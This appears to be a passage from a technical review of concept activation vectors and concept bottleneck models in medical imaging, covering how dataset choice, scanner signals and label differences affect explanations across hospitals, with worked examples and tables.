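The images without the concept affect the CAV as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma in the public ISIC 2019 collection, with an AUROC of 0.91. They took 12 clinical concepts from derm7pt and used 70 images for each. The concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images, but 60 to 75% accurate when the negatives were images that derm7pt marks as lacking the concept.

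Both kinds of CAV gave plausible explanations. Atypical and irregular structures had high TCAV scores for malignant lesions, and for many concepts the scores agreed across layers. But when Nicolson and colleagues compared the CAVs, those for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar. They suspect the shared negatives caused this, because two CAVs that both separate lesions with vessels from lesions without them would both partly represent the presence of vessels. The similarity disappeared with random negatives, but those CAVs were too inaccurate to trust. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

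This weakens the evidence from the two skin collections, because it shows that scores can match the textbook even when the CAVs do not represent their concepts. This could happen, for example, because most signs of malignancy occur together in melanomas. A direction that only roughly separated melanomas from naevi would then raise the melanoma output, whichever sign it was meant to represent. Lucieri and colleagues used another network and chose their negatives differently, so their CAVs may have been better, but scores that match the textbook are not enough to show this.

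For a concept such as "irregular vessels", the remedy is to use lesions with regular vessels as negatives, so that both groups contain vessels and differ mainly in how regular the vessels are. A concept activation vector (CAV) for "vessels present" would still need lesions without vessels as negatives.

### Companion features, positions and layers

Concepts that occur together cause a related problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They demonstrated it with Elements, a set of generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which they controlled what each class depended on. In one version, only triangles could be red. The network trained on it had a high TCAV score for "red" in the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the class. But it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it was probably not relying on red. The score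 was high because the CAV for "red" also represented "triangle".

In the Elements experiment, the network's own training images linked the two concepts. A link in the concept examples could have a similar effect. If most veils in one collection occur in lesions with irregular pigmentation, the veil CAV from that collection will probably also capture some irregular pigmentation. A collection with fewer such lesions would give a different CAV and perhaps a different score for the same network.

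A CAV can also encode where a concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of an image. A CAV built from examples with stripes on the left had a high score for this class, while one built from examples with stripes on the right often had no significant effect. In the melanoma network, the CAVs for clinical concepts drew mostly on the centre of the image, where the lesion is. The CAV for dark borders, which are blacked-out areas at the edge of the image, drew mainly on the top. Randomly flipping the examples made this CAV more accurate, which suggests that the dark borders in the original examples were more often on one side. Examples from a clinic that frames its images differently could therefore produce a different CAV for reasons unrelated to the skin.

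TCAV results can differ between layers within one collection, and a comparison between two collections also has to allow for this. Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on a network only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. They measured consistency with a score that is 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers lie on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if the layers are evenly divided. In a network for everyday photographs, the average was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture appeared to raise the malignant output in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. If derm7pt and PH² gave conflicting results for such a concept in a single layer, that would be weak evidence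 of a difference between the collections.

Nicolson and colleagues say the study by Lucieri and colleagues is one of the studies that could have benefited from checking layers, entanglement and position. The Lucieri study reported scores from only one layer.

### Concepts measured in other tissue

In their histopathology study, Graziani and colleagues separated the concept examples from the classifier's own data more than most studies do. They trained a ResNet-101 network to recognise tumours using more than 40,000 patches of lymph node tissue from the Camelyon16 and Camelyon17 collections. The nuclear measurements came from 300 patches of breast tissue in another collection, which has more than 21,000 outlined cell nuclei from several organs. That collection has no tumour labels, so they could not check whether the network classified those patches correctly.

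They could check whether the concepts were related to the network's output. Across the breast patches, the contrast within the nuclei had the strongest correlation with the predicted tumour probability, at 0.41. They then fitted regression concept vectors at several layers. From the early layers onward, the activations captured every measurement except the Euler coefficient and eccentricity, which describes how elongated a nucleus is. They computed the derivatives along these vectors on 300 lymph node patches and repeated the scoring 30 times. Eccentricity was not significant at the 1% level with either TCAV or Br.

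The scores from lymph node tissue broadly matched the correlations in breast tissue, which is some evidence that the concepts carried over. But the two results are not independent, because the correlations and the vectors both came from the same breast patches. Graziani and colleagues also computed R² only on the breast patches. Testing whether the "contrast" vector still followed contrast in lymph nodes would require outlining nuclei in a sample of Camelyon patches and comparing the measured contrast with the value the vector predicts.

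Measurements have an advantage over labels such as "irregular" because two laboratories can apply the same formula to the same outlines, but measurements still depend on how the image was made. A darker stain changes the contrast within a nucleus, and a different magnification changes its area in pixels. Measurements of the same concept may therefore not be comparable between two collections unless the analyst first puts them on a common scale.

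### How much the CAV varies by chance

Before attributing a difference in scores to the collections, an analyst needs to know how much the score would vary between samples from the same collection. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives part of the answer by proving that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows, so doubling N halves the variance. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, using networks for images, text and tables, agreed with the proof.

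The TCAV score does not necessarily become more stable at the same rate. In many of the experiments, its variance fell at first and then levelled off, probably because derivatives near zero keep changing sign. Averaging scores from several independent runs helps, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. With 2,000 random images, it is therefore better to compute many CAVs from modest groups and average their scores than to compute one CAV from all 2,000.

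The proof keeps the concept examples fixed and varies only the random images, so it does not account for which patients with veils happened to enter the collection. When the concept examples come from another dataset, this is the most important source of uncertainty. Even if an analyst added random images until every run gave practically the same CAV, that CAV would still depend on the 36 veils in PH².

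An analyst can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 36 of the 182 veil images in derm7pt, together with as many negatives as PH² supplied, and computing a TCAV score each time. The spread of these scores shows how much the score would vary for a collection the size of PH² if nothing else differed. If the PH² score lies within the spread, the small sample is enough to explain the disagreement. If it lies well outside, the images or the labels probably differ systematically. Where several images come from one patient, the analyst should draw patients rather than single images, because pictures of the same lesion add little new information.

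### When the labels follow different rules

Two collections can give different explanations of the same network because their annotators used a word differently. For example, derm7pt records whether streaks are regular or irregular, but PH² does not. A CAV for "streaks" depends on the proportion of each kind among its examples. In derm7pt, 237 of the 333 images with streaks (71%) have irregular ones, while the proportion in PH² is unknown.

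A simple calculation shows how this could reverse a result. Suppose the analyst computes each CAV as the difference between the average activations with and without streaks. The CAV for all streaks is then a weighted average of the CAVs for the two kinds (before scaling, which does not affect the sign). Suppose also that, for a given melanoma image, the melanoma output has a derivative of +0.3 along the irregular CAV and −0.5 along the regular one. With 71% irregular streaks, the derivative for "streaks" is

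0.71 × 0.3 − 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ +0.07

In a collection where only 30% were irregular, it would be

0.30 × 0.3 − 0.70 × 0.5 = −0.26

The first collection would suggest that streaks count towards melanoma, and the second that they count against it. Both derivatives are correct and are calculated for the same network and image, but "streaks" means something different in each.

The two photograph collections also differ in vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues list units that are labelled "plant" using ADE20k and "potted plant" using Pascal, as well as an "autobus" in one that is a "bus" in the other. These are easy to recognise as differences in naming, but two medical collections may use the same word while their annotators apply it differently. For example, one group may mark a faint veil as present where the other would mark it as absent. Lucieri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts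 often disagreed on skin lesions. They suggest that annotators should follow a single school of dermatology, but acknowledge that this would take a great deal of expert time.

An analyst can separate the effect of the labels from that of the images by having each collection's annotators label a sample from the other, so that the same images have two sets of labels. If the score changes when only the labels change, the annotation rules are at least partly responsible. A change in score when the same annotators label different images comes from the images, perhaps because of the camera or the patients. Without this step, an analyst who gets different scores with derm7pt and PH² cannot tell whether the network treats the two clinics' lesions differently.

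### Choosing concept examples for a new hospital

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) advise analysts to try several sets of concept examples and several layers, and to test CAVs on separate examples from different sites and scanners. They also recommend including control concepts that should have no influence, because a high score for one of them would suggest a spurious result. Their advice is based on a review of more than 100 studies, not on an experiment comparing ways of choosing examples. They report that pathology studies rarely test explanations across sites, and that most use test images from the institution that supplied the training data.

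No fixed number of examples is enough for every concept. With 70 images per concept, the CAVs for clinical concepts in the melanoma case were at most 75% accurate, and the 25 to 36 examples of the rarer concepts in PH² are too few for a reliable comparison. A practical approach is to keep adding examples until neither the accuracy on separate images nor the TCAV score changes much. Accuracy on the training examples does not show whether there are enough examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each CAV on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable because an activation contains far more numbers than there were images.

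Each site should supply images both with and without the concept. If the images with a veil came from one clinic and those without it from another, the linear classifier could separate them by the cameras' colour tones, and the "veil" CAV would partly represent the difference between cameras. The images without the concept should also match those with it in diagnosis and framing as closely as possible. For a sign of malignancy, they should include melanomas that lack the sign, since otherwise the CAV may only separate melanomas from naevi.

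The new hospital needs its own labelled images to test the CAV. With 50 local images with veils and 50 without, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large drop. If examples come from several hospitals, the analyst can leave out one hospital at a time, compute the CAV from the others, and test it on the one left out. An average over all the hospitals could hide a CAV that fails at one of them. Sorting the local images by their position along the CAV, as Lucieri and colleagues did with their test images, can also help if a dermatologist then looks at both ends. The dermatologist may notice that the images at the "veil" end are merely blue, which the accuracy would not show.

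A CAV needs good accuracy on local images, but this does not prove that it represents the concept, since a companion feature may be present at the new hospital too. Strict accuracy limits can also make an explanation less informative. In the melanoma case, the CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders had accuracies of 80 to 90%, while those for clinical concepts reached at most 75%. A rule that accepted only CAVs above 80% would have removed every clinical sign and kept the artefacts. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue for using only concepts that are easy to learn, because a network is unlikely to base its prediction on something harder to recognise than the class itself. It is safer for a hospital to mark clinical concepts that fail the accuracy limit as untested, so that doctors do not take their absence from the explanation to mean that the network ignores them.

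## Comparing concept directions between datasets

An analyst who computes one "veil" CAV from derm7pt and another from a new hospital's images can compare them by measuring the angle between them, testing each on the other collection's images, or comparing how the two explanations rank the concepts. These methods need different data and can give conflicting results for the same two CAVs.

| Measure | What the analyst needs | Use with two separately trained networks |
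|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two CAVs | Concept examples from both datasets | Only after aligning the activations |
| Accuracy of dataset A's CAV on dataset B's images | A's CAV and threshold, and concept labels in B | Only after aligning the activations |
| Rank correlation of concept profiles | Importance values for the same list of concepts | Yes |

### The angle between two CAVs

The cosine similarity of two CAVs u and v is

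cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. A right angle gives 0 and opposite directions give −1, while 0.41 means an angle of 66°.

In a layer with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore clearly above chance, but only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

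CAVs with a low cosine similarity can still detect the same concept. If veils raise two of a network's activations equally, and either is enough to recognise a veil, one dataset might give the CAV (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, yet both detect veils. This may partly explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found nearly unrelated CAVs that each worked well on its own photographs.

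The cosine also gives every activation the same weight, including those that hardly vary between images. To account for this, the analyst can calculate u·f(x) and v·f(x) for a few hundred of the new hospital's images and correlate the two lists. If the correlation is high, both CAVs rank the lesions in nearly the same order, even if their cosine is low. This check needs no concept labels from the hospital, but it cannot show whether the ranking is related to veils.

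### Testing a CAV on the other dataset

Testing dataset A's CAV on labelled images from dataset B requires a comparison with a CAV trained on B. Suppose a veil CAV from A has an AUROC of 0.85 on A's images and 0.70 on B's. If a CAV trained on B's examples reaches only 0.72 on separate images from B, veils are harder to recognise in B, and A's CAV is nearly as good as the local one. If the local CAV reaches 0.86, A's CAV fits B's images badly.

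Accuracy can fall even when the direction is still right. Suppose a scanner adds the same offset s to every activation. For a CAV computed as a difference of averages, the offset cancels:

(average with concept + s) − (average without concept + s) = average with concept − average without concept

If a new scanner shifts every image by the same amount along the CAV, the CAV and its cosine with the old CAV stay the same, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place. For example, if images without veils average 0 along the CAV and images with veils average 1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 84% of each group correctly. After the new scanner moves every image up by 0.5, the same threshold correctly classifies 98% of images with veils but only half of those without. With groups of equal size, accuracy drops to 74%. The AUROC remains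 0.92 because the order of the images has not changed.

An analyst can distinguish these cases by reporting both accuracy and AUROC. If only the accuracy has dropped, the hospital can adjust the threshold using a small set of labelled images. A lower AUROC means that the direction no longer fits or that the new images are noisier. A misplaced threshold affects any method that uses the predicted presence of the concept, but not a TCAV score, which uses only the direction.

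### Directions in separately trained networks

The cosine between CAVs from two separately trained networks is meaningless because the networks' activations have no common order. For example, if a layer has two activations and veils raise only the first, the veil CAV is (1, 0). Swapping the two activations, along with the weights that connect them to the neighbouring layers, changes the CAV to (0, 1) but leaves the network's output for every image the same. The cosine between the two CAVs is 0. Separate training runs can differ by such swaps and by much more complicated rearrangements. If the layers have different sizes, the cosine is undefined.

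To compare CAVs from two networks, the analyst first has to align the activations by running the same images through both networks and finding the matrix M that brings M·f₁(x) as close as possible to f₂(x). Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two networks' activations for image x. A difference-of-averages CAV u from the first network becomes Mu in the second, where the analyst can compare it with that network's own CAV. The analyst also needs to test M on separate images, because if an activation has more numbers than there are shared images, M can fit those images perfectly and be wrong for all others.

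It is easier to compare how well each network separates the same concept examples. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues did this with retinal photographs in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), which presents a training method that steers a network towards clinical concepts. They trained one ResNet-50 on the APTOS collection and another on FGADR, which has outlines of individual lesions. They made concept examples by pasting lesions from FGADR onto healthy retinas, and negative examples by pasting patches of healthy tissue in the same way, so that signs of editing would not reveal which images contained the concept.

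Corbetta and colleagues computed each CAV from 128 images and tested it on 64 others. The accuracies were similar in the two networks, so they concluded that the concepts do not depend heavily on the data used to train the network. Accuracy depended more on the number of source images. It was close to chance when each example contained lesions from only one source image, but improved substantially with five and again with ten.

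The finding is about whether the networks recognize the concepts, not whether they use them to make predictions. The concept examples also came from FGADR in both cases, so the test changed only the network. Corbetta and colleagues started from networks trained on everyday photographs, and these networks may already have separated the pasted lesions, which could explain the similar accuracy. Repeating the test before any training on retinal images would show how much that training added.

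### Comparing the order of the concepts

A concept profile contains one importance value per concept, so an analyst can compare profiles from different networks without aligning them. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of concepts and d is the difference between a concept's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

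Most medical profiles contain few concepts, so the correlation is imprecise. With eight concepts, it has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. A high correlation can also come mostly from the difference between benign and malignant signs. Of the eight derm7pt concepts whose effects Lucieri and colleagues reported, five raised the melanoma output and three lowered it. If two networks agreed on this division but ranked the concepts at random within each group, the expected correlation would still be 0.71. The analyst has to compare the order within each group to find out whether the networks agree on more than this division.

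Another problem is that in the last layers of many networks, every TCAV score is 0 or 1, so most concepts are tied and there is hardly any ranking to compare.

Profiles can cover more concepts if a model labels the images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score how closely each image matches the name of each concept. It then fits a linear model that predicts these scores from the activations of the network under study, takes the CAV from that linear model, and uses the directional derivative along the CAV as the concept's importance. An analyst could apply this to dozens of concepts at two hospitals without having a doctor label anything. But if the vision-language model mistakes a bluish cast for a veil, the same mistake will affect both profiles and could make them agree.

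### Atelectasis in two chest X-ray collections

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, by Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, has the clearest published comparison of concept directions between medical datasets. They computed CAVs for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from the NIH and CheXpert collections. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. It was trained on X-rays without using diagnosis labels.

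For each CAV, Maksudov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the compressed versions of 250 X-rays with atelectasis and 250 without. They repeated this with other batches from the same collection and also averaged the resulting vectors, reporting ten vectors per average. The table gives the mean cosines.

| Vectors compared | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
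| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Either collection with random vectors | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the vectors are stable across datasets. The cosines show that the two datasets' vectors have something in common, but being more similar than random vectors is a weak test. Comparing them with a vector for a different finding, such as fluid around the lungs, would be a better one. If the NIH vector for atelectasis were as similar to the CheXpert vector for fluid as to the one for atelectasis, the common part might reflect severe illness in general. The published cosines cover only atelectasis, so they can't rule this out.

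Maksudov and colleagues used the diagnosis itself as the concept, so anything that differs between patients with and without atelectasis can influence the CAV, including age and other diseases. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, using different procedures for the two collections. Because the autoencoder does not output a diagnosis, the experiment cannot show whether a classifier would use this direction, or whether its TCAV scores would agree between the collections.

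A second test in the paper casts doubt on the atelectasis vectors. Maksudov and colleagues added each vector to an X-ray's compressed version, reconstructed the image, and measured how well the changed area matched a box marking the finding, dividing the shared area by the combined area. For an enlarged heart, the averaged NIH vector scored 0.36 and the CheXpert vector 0.22. For atelectasis, the scores were only 0.04 and 0.03, so the cosine of 0.41 compares two directions that barely reproduce the visible sign. They suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly and that atelectasis varies too much in position.

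### Correcting the cosine for noise

Single vectors from the same collection had cosines of only 0.27 and 0.22, so much of the difference between an NIH vector and a CheXpert vector may come from the choice of images. An analyst can correct for this. Suppose each CAV consists of its dataset's true direction plus random noise. In a layer with many numbers, the noise is nearly at right angles to everything else. It makes the CAV longer but adds almost nothing to the dot product, which lowers every cosine. The correction is

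corrected cosine = c_AB / √(c_AA × c_BB)

where c_AB is the average cosine between CAVs from datasets A and B, and c_AA and c_BB are the averages between CAVs from separate samples of the same dataset. If c_AA and c_BB are both 0.25, two datasets with exactly the same true direction will have a c_AB of only 0.25. The correction raises it to 1.

Maksudov and colleagues did not make this correction, so the values that follow are calculations from their table and not results of their paper. For the single vectors, the formula gives

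0.101 / √(0.265 × 0.218) = 0.42

which is close to the 0.41 between the averaged vectors.

However, the within-collection figures appear to include the comparison of each vector with itself, which always gives 1. Their standard deviations are 0.24 for NIH and 0.26 for CheXpert, against 0.08 for pairs from different collections. Ten self-comparisons among 100 pairs would produce almost exactly this spread. Assuming ten vectors per collection, removing the self-comparisons lowers the NIH figure to (100 × 0.265 − 10) / 90 = 0.183 and the CheXpert figure to 0.131. The corrected cosine is then

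0.101 / √(0.183 × 0.131) = 0.65

One entry in the table does not fit this assumption well. Averages of ten independent vectors should have a cosine of about 0.69 for NIH and 0.60 for CheXpert, but the reported value is 0.97 for both. The averages may have shared many images, or each may have combined far more than ten vectors. If each combined far more vectors, the averages contain little noise and 0.41 needs almost no correction. The true cosine could therefore plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65. That is much higher than the 0.10 between single vectors, but even a cosine of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of 49°.

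The amount of noise also depends on how the analyst computes the CAVs. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser et al., 2025) uses averages of activations instead of fitting a classifier. For findings in MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, its repeated CAVs were more similar to one another than those from support vector machines. Two studies with different methods could thus report different cosines for the same pair of datasets. Schnoor and colleagues show that the 1/N rule for the variance holds for several kinds of CAV, so more images reduce the noise with any of the usual methods. By that rule, using 5,000 X-rays per vector instead of 500 would raise the within-NIH cosine from 0.18 to about 0.69.

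The correction works only if samples from the same dataset have no patients in common. Shared patients make c_AA too high and the corrected cosine too low. The correction does not remove errors that recur in every sample from a dataset, such as a link between the concept and a scanner.

### When a scanner signal enters the CAV

A scanner's offset does not cancel out of a difference-of-averages CAV if the scanner took a larger share of the images with the concept than of the images without it. This could happen at a hospital that sends suspicious moles to a specialist unit with its own camera.

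Suppose a veil moves an activation by 1 along one direction, and the specialist camera moves it by 2 along a perpendicular direction. The camera took 80% of the images with veils and 20% of those without. If the "veil" CAV is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, it has a component of 1 along the veil direction and 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 along the camera direction. Its length is √(1² + 1.2²) = 1.56, so its cosine is 1/1.56 = 0.64 with the veil direction and 1.2/1.56 = 0.77 with the camera direction. The "veil" CAV is therefore closer to the camera direction than to the veil direction.

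The next table compares this CAV, from dataset A, with CAVs from dataset B, which uses the same camera but a different mixture of images.

| Share of B's images from the camera (with veil / without veil) | B's CAV (veil, camera) | Cosine of B's CAV with the veil direction | Cosine between A's and B's CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | (1, 1.2) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 65% / 35% | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
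| 50% / 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 20% / 80% | (1, −1.2) | 0.64 | −0.18 |

The two CAVs agree perfectly when both datasets have the same imbalance, although both are wrong to the same degree. If B is balanced, its CAV is exactly right, but the cosine between the two drops to 0.64. Reversing the imbalance gives a cosine of −0.18, and an analyst might conclude that the network represents veils in unrelated ways at the two hospitals, even though it responds to a veil identically at both.

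These numbers apply to a difference of averages. A linear classifier can give less weight to the camera signal, because that signal varies widely within each group. Suppose all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread within groups, would then produce a CAV whose cosine with the veil direction is 0.95. The cosine between CAVs from datasets with opposite imbalances would be 0.80 instead of −0.18. But the method needs enough images to estimate the spread. With only a few dozen images and thousands of activations, the analyst has to constrain the classifier heavily, which moves its direction back towards the difference of averages.

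### Hospital signals in pathology networks

The best measurements of how strongly real networks encode a hospital or scanner come from pathology. Many pathology developers train their classifiers on the activations of foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled tissue images. Any hospital signal in those activations is therefore available to every classifier and CAV built on them.

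de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models with 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. From the activations of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple linear classifier identified the centre with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. They also classified each patch by the patches most similar to it. When this gave the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the most similar patch of that wrong type came from the same centre in over 95% of cases. Chance would give 20%.

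Newer models still contain the signal. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of them on lymph node images from Camelyon. Classifying each patch by its nearest neighbours identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 100%, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93 to 99%. Since nearly all the models encoded both, Grisi and colleagues measured which had more influence on the distances between patches:

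margin = (d_centre − d_tissue) / (d_centre + d_tissue)

For each patch, d_tissue is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from other centres, and d_centre is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the other class from the same centre. The margin is positive when d_tissue is smaller than d_centre, which means that tissue class affects the distances more than centre does. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven, ranging from −0.44 to 0.20. Every model had a zero or negative margin for at least 9% of patches.

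Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data in which centre and tissue class were increasingly correlated, like the camera and the veils in the example above. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy (rank correlation 0.88 on Camelyon). This is good evidence that an imbalance between centres can distort a CAV, since CAVs usually come from the same kind of classifier. The effect could be larger for subtle clinical concepts, such as slightly irregular nuclei, because they probably change the activations less than tumour tissue does. The same imbalance would then turn their CAVs further towards the difference between centres.

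However, a strong hospital signal does not necessarily make the diagnosis less accurate. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), Chai, Chen and colleagues tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models, including Virchow, performed well despite these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Yet Grisi and colleagues could identify the centre from Virchow's activations with 94% accuracy. A classifier can make predictions without using a signal in its input, but a CAV computed from badly balanced examples may still include that signal.

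Part of the hospital signal comes from the scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's activations for images from five Dutch centres. Images from the three centres with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while images from the other two, which had different scanners, formed a separate cluster for each centre. Two hospitals with the same scanner model could therefore have the same error in their CAVs, as in the first row of the camera table.

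Filiot and colleagues also compared images of the same tissue from seven scanners. In a two-dimensional plot of another model's activations, each scanner's images formed a cloud of similar shape that seemed only to have shifted position. If every image moved by the same amount, difference-of-averages CAVs would be safe whenever one scanner took all the images. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) tested how much of the difference between scanners a uniform shift explains, using tissue scanned on five devices. Subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced the mean distance between activations for the same tissue from 18.7 to 11.3 in one model and from 17.6 to 13.8 in another. A uniform shift therefore accounts for about 39% of the distance in the first model and 21% in the second, and the rest varies from one piece of tissue to the next.

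Not all of this remainder affects a CAV. A new scanner changes a difference-of-averages CAV by

(average shift of images with the concept) − (average shift of images without it)

so variation unrelated to the concept largely averages out. Hou and Huang did not compute CAVs, and the size of this difference for clinical concepts is unknown. It could be substantial for a concept such as dark nuclei, if a scanner changes dark areas more than pale ones.

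Fine-tuning can reduce the hospital signal. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. Phikon-v2's activations grouped the Dutch images by centre before fine-tuning and by whether they contained tumour afterwards. But fine-tuning also changes the activations, so a hospital that installs the new version has to recompute its CAVs, and it has to align the two versions before comparing the new CAVs with the old ones by cosine similarity.

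The images that Hou and Huang used, from *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025), would allow a direct test of how the scanner affects a CAV. The dataset covers 480 pieces of tissue, each scanned on the same five devices. When Ryu and colleagues plotted all the images without matching them by tissue, the images from different scanners overlapped and the scanners seemed to differ little. Comparing scans of the same piece of tissue showed clear differences between scanners. If a pathologist labelled a concept once for each piece, an analyst could compute one CAV per scanner from the same tissue and labels. Any difference beyond the noise from fitting the CAVs would then come from the scanners.

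## Concept bottleneck models at a new site

A change of scanner can also make a concept bottleneck model's explanations wrong, even though the model computes its diagnosis only from named concepts. In y = f(g(x)), g predicts the concepts and f is usually a weighted sum of those predictions. Training fixes the weights, so if a veil counts twice as much as irregular streaks at one hospital, it does at every hospital. If an analyst uses the weights as the concept profile, any two sites will agree perfectly, but only because the weights do not depend on the images. The edge weights in the breast-mass prototype classifier are also fixed, so they too are the same at every site.

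The concept predictions do depend on the images. Suppose

melanoma logit = 2 × veil + 1 × irregular streaks − 1.5

where both predictions lie between 0 and 1. For a lesion with a veil, g returns 0.9 for the veil and 0.2 for streaks, so the logit is 0.5, which favours melanoma. If another hospital's camera makes g return only 0.3 for the same veil, the logit falls to −0.7. The explanation still describes the arithmetic correctly, because f did use a veil value of 0.3. But a doctor would take it to mean that the lesion probably has no veil, which is false.

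*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a bottleneck model can fail on new data. The table shows how each could happen at a skin clinic.

| What fails | Example | Effect of correcting every concept by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The concept predictions, g | A colour cast hides a veil that is there | Restores the diagnosis if the weights are sound |
| The weights in f | Veils are as common in the new clinic's benign lesions as in its melanomas | None, because the predictions were already right |
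| The list of concepts | Some of the new clinic's melanomas have none of the listed signs | None for these lesions, because no listed concept describes them |

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used computer-drawn robots to measure the effect of an incomplete concept list. A known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts, including whether its feet are pointy or flat. The concept list instead named the six specific foot shapes found in the training images, but 40% of the test robots had one of four other shapes. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list contained the general distinction between pointy and flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%. A medical concept list that describes a sign only in the forms it takes at one hospital could fail in the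 same way elsewhere.

### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept score carries information about the diagnosis that the concept itself does not contain. Training can encourage it. Developers often train g and f together by minimising

loss = λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the diagnosis)

where λ sets the balance between the two errors. The diagnosis term rewards any adjustment of the concept scores that improves the diagnosis, even if the adjustment has nothing to do with the concepts.

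In an invented example, a training hospital photographs 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions. Veils appear in 40 of the melanomas and 5 of the benign lesions. The hospital lays a ruler beside every melanoma. The model gives a veil score of 0.7 to a lesion with a veil and 0.1 to one without, but g has learned to add 0.2 when it detects a ruler. The model diagnoses melanoma if the score is above 0.2.

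| Lesions photographed with a ruler | Veil predictions on the correct side of 0.5 | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas only (training hospital) | 100% | 97.5% |
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

The model predicts the veil perfectly at all three hospitals and gives it the same weight at each. Checking the predictions and the weight would not reveal that the model used the ruler to diagnose most of the melanomas at the training hospital. The explanation was already wrong before the model moved, but the error became visible in the accuracy only with the new photographs.

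Developers can check for leakage before a model leaves the training hospital. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The answers stay the same, so if accuracy falls, f was using other information in the scores. In the ruler example, accuracy at the training hospital would drop from 97.5% to 67.5%. The test requires images with a known diagnosis but doesn't require concept labels, so a new hospital can run it too.

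In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues found leakage in models whose concepts came from automatic tools, such as a language model that lists the concepts or an image-text model that labels the pictures. Replacing the scores with the models' own answers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the correct answers. With one automatically labelled set, correcting all the concepts lowered the standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They report that accuracy also dropped on two real datasets. When the concepts were those of the true rule, correcting them raised the standard model's accuracy on the robots from 84.5% to 92.0%.

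A bottleneck built from CAVs can leak even if nobody trains g and f together. Choi and colleagues write such a model as

output = W·C·a + b

where a is the image's activation, the rows of C are the concept vectors, and W contains the weights. The product W·C is simply a set of weights on the activation. BiomedCLIP, a medical image-text network in their experiments, produces activations of 512 numbers. With 512 independent concept vectors, some choice of W would reproduce any linear classifier on those activations, including one that relies on rulers. This would be true even if the concept vectors were random. A shorter list restricts the model more, but each score still includes whatever else lies along its CAV, such as a camera signal. A uniform scanner offset, which has no effect on a difference-of-averages CAV, also changes these scores and can change the diagnosis.

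### White blood cells in a different stain

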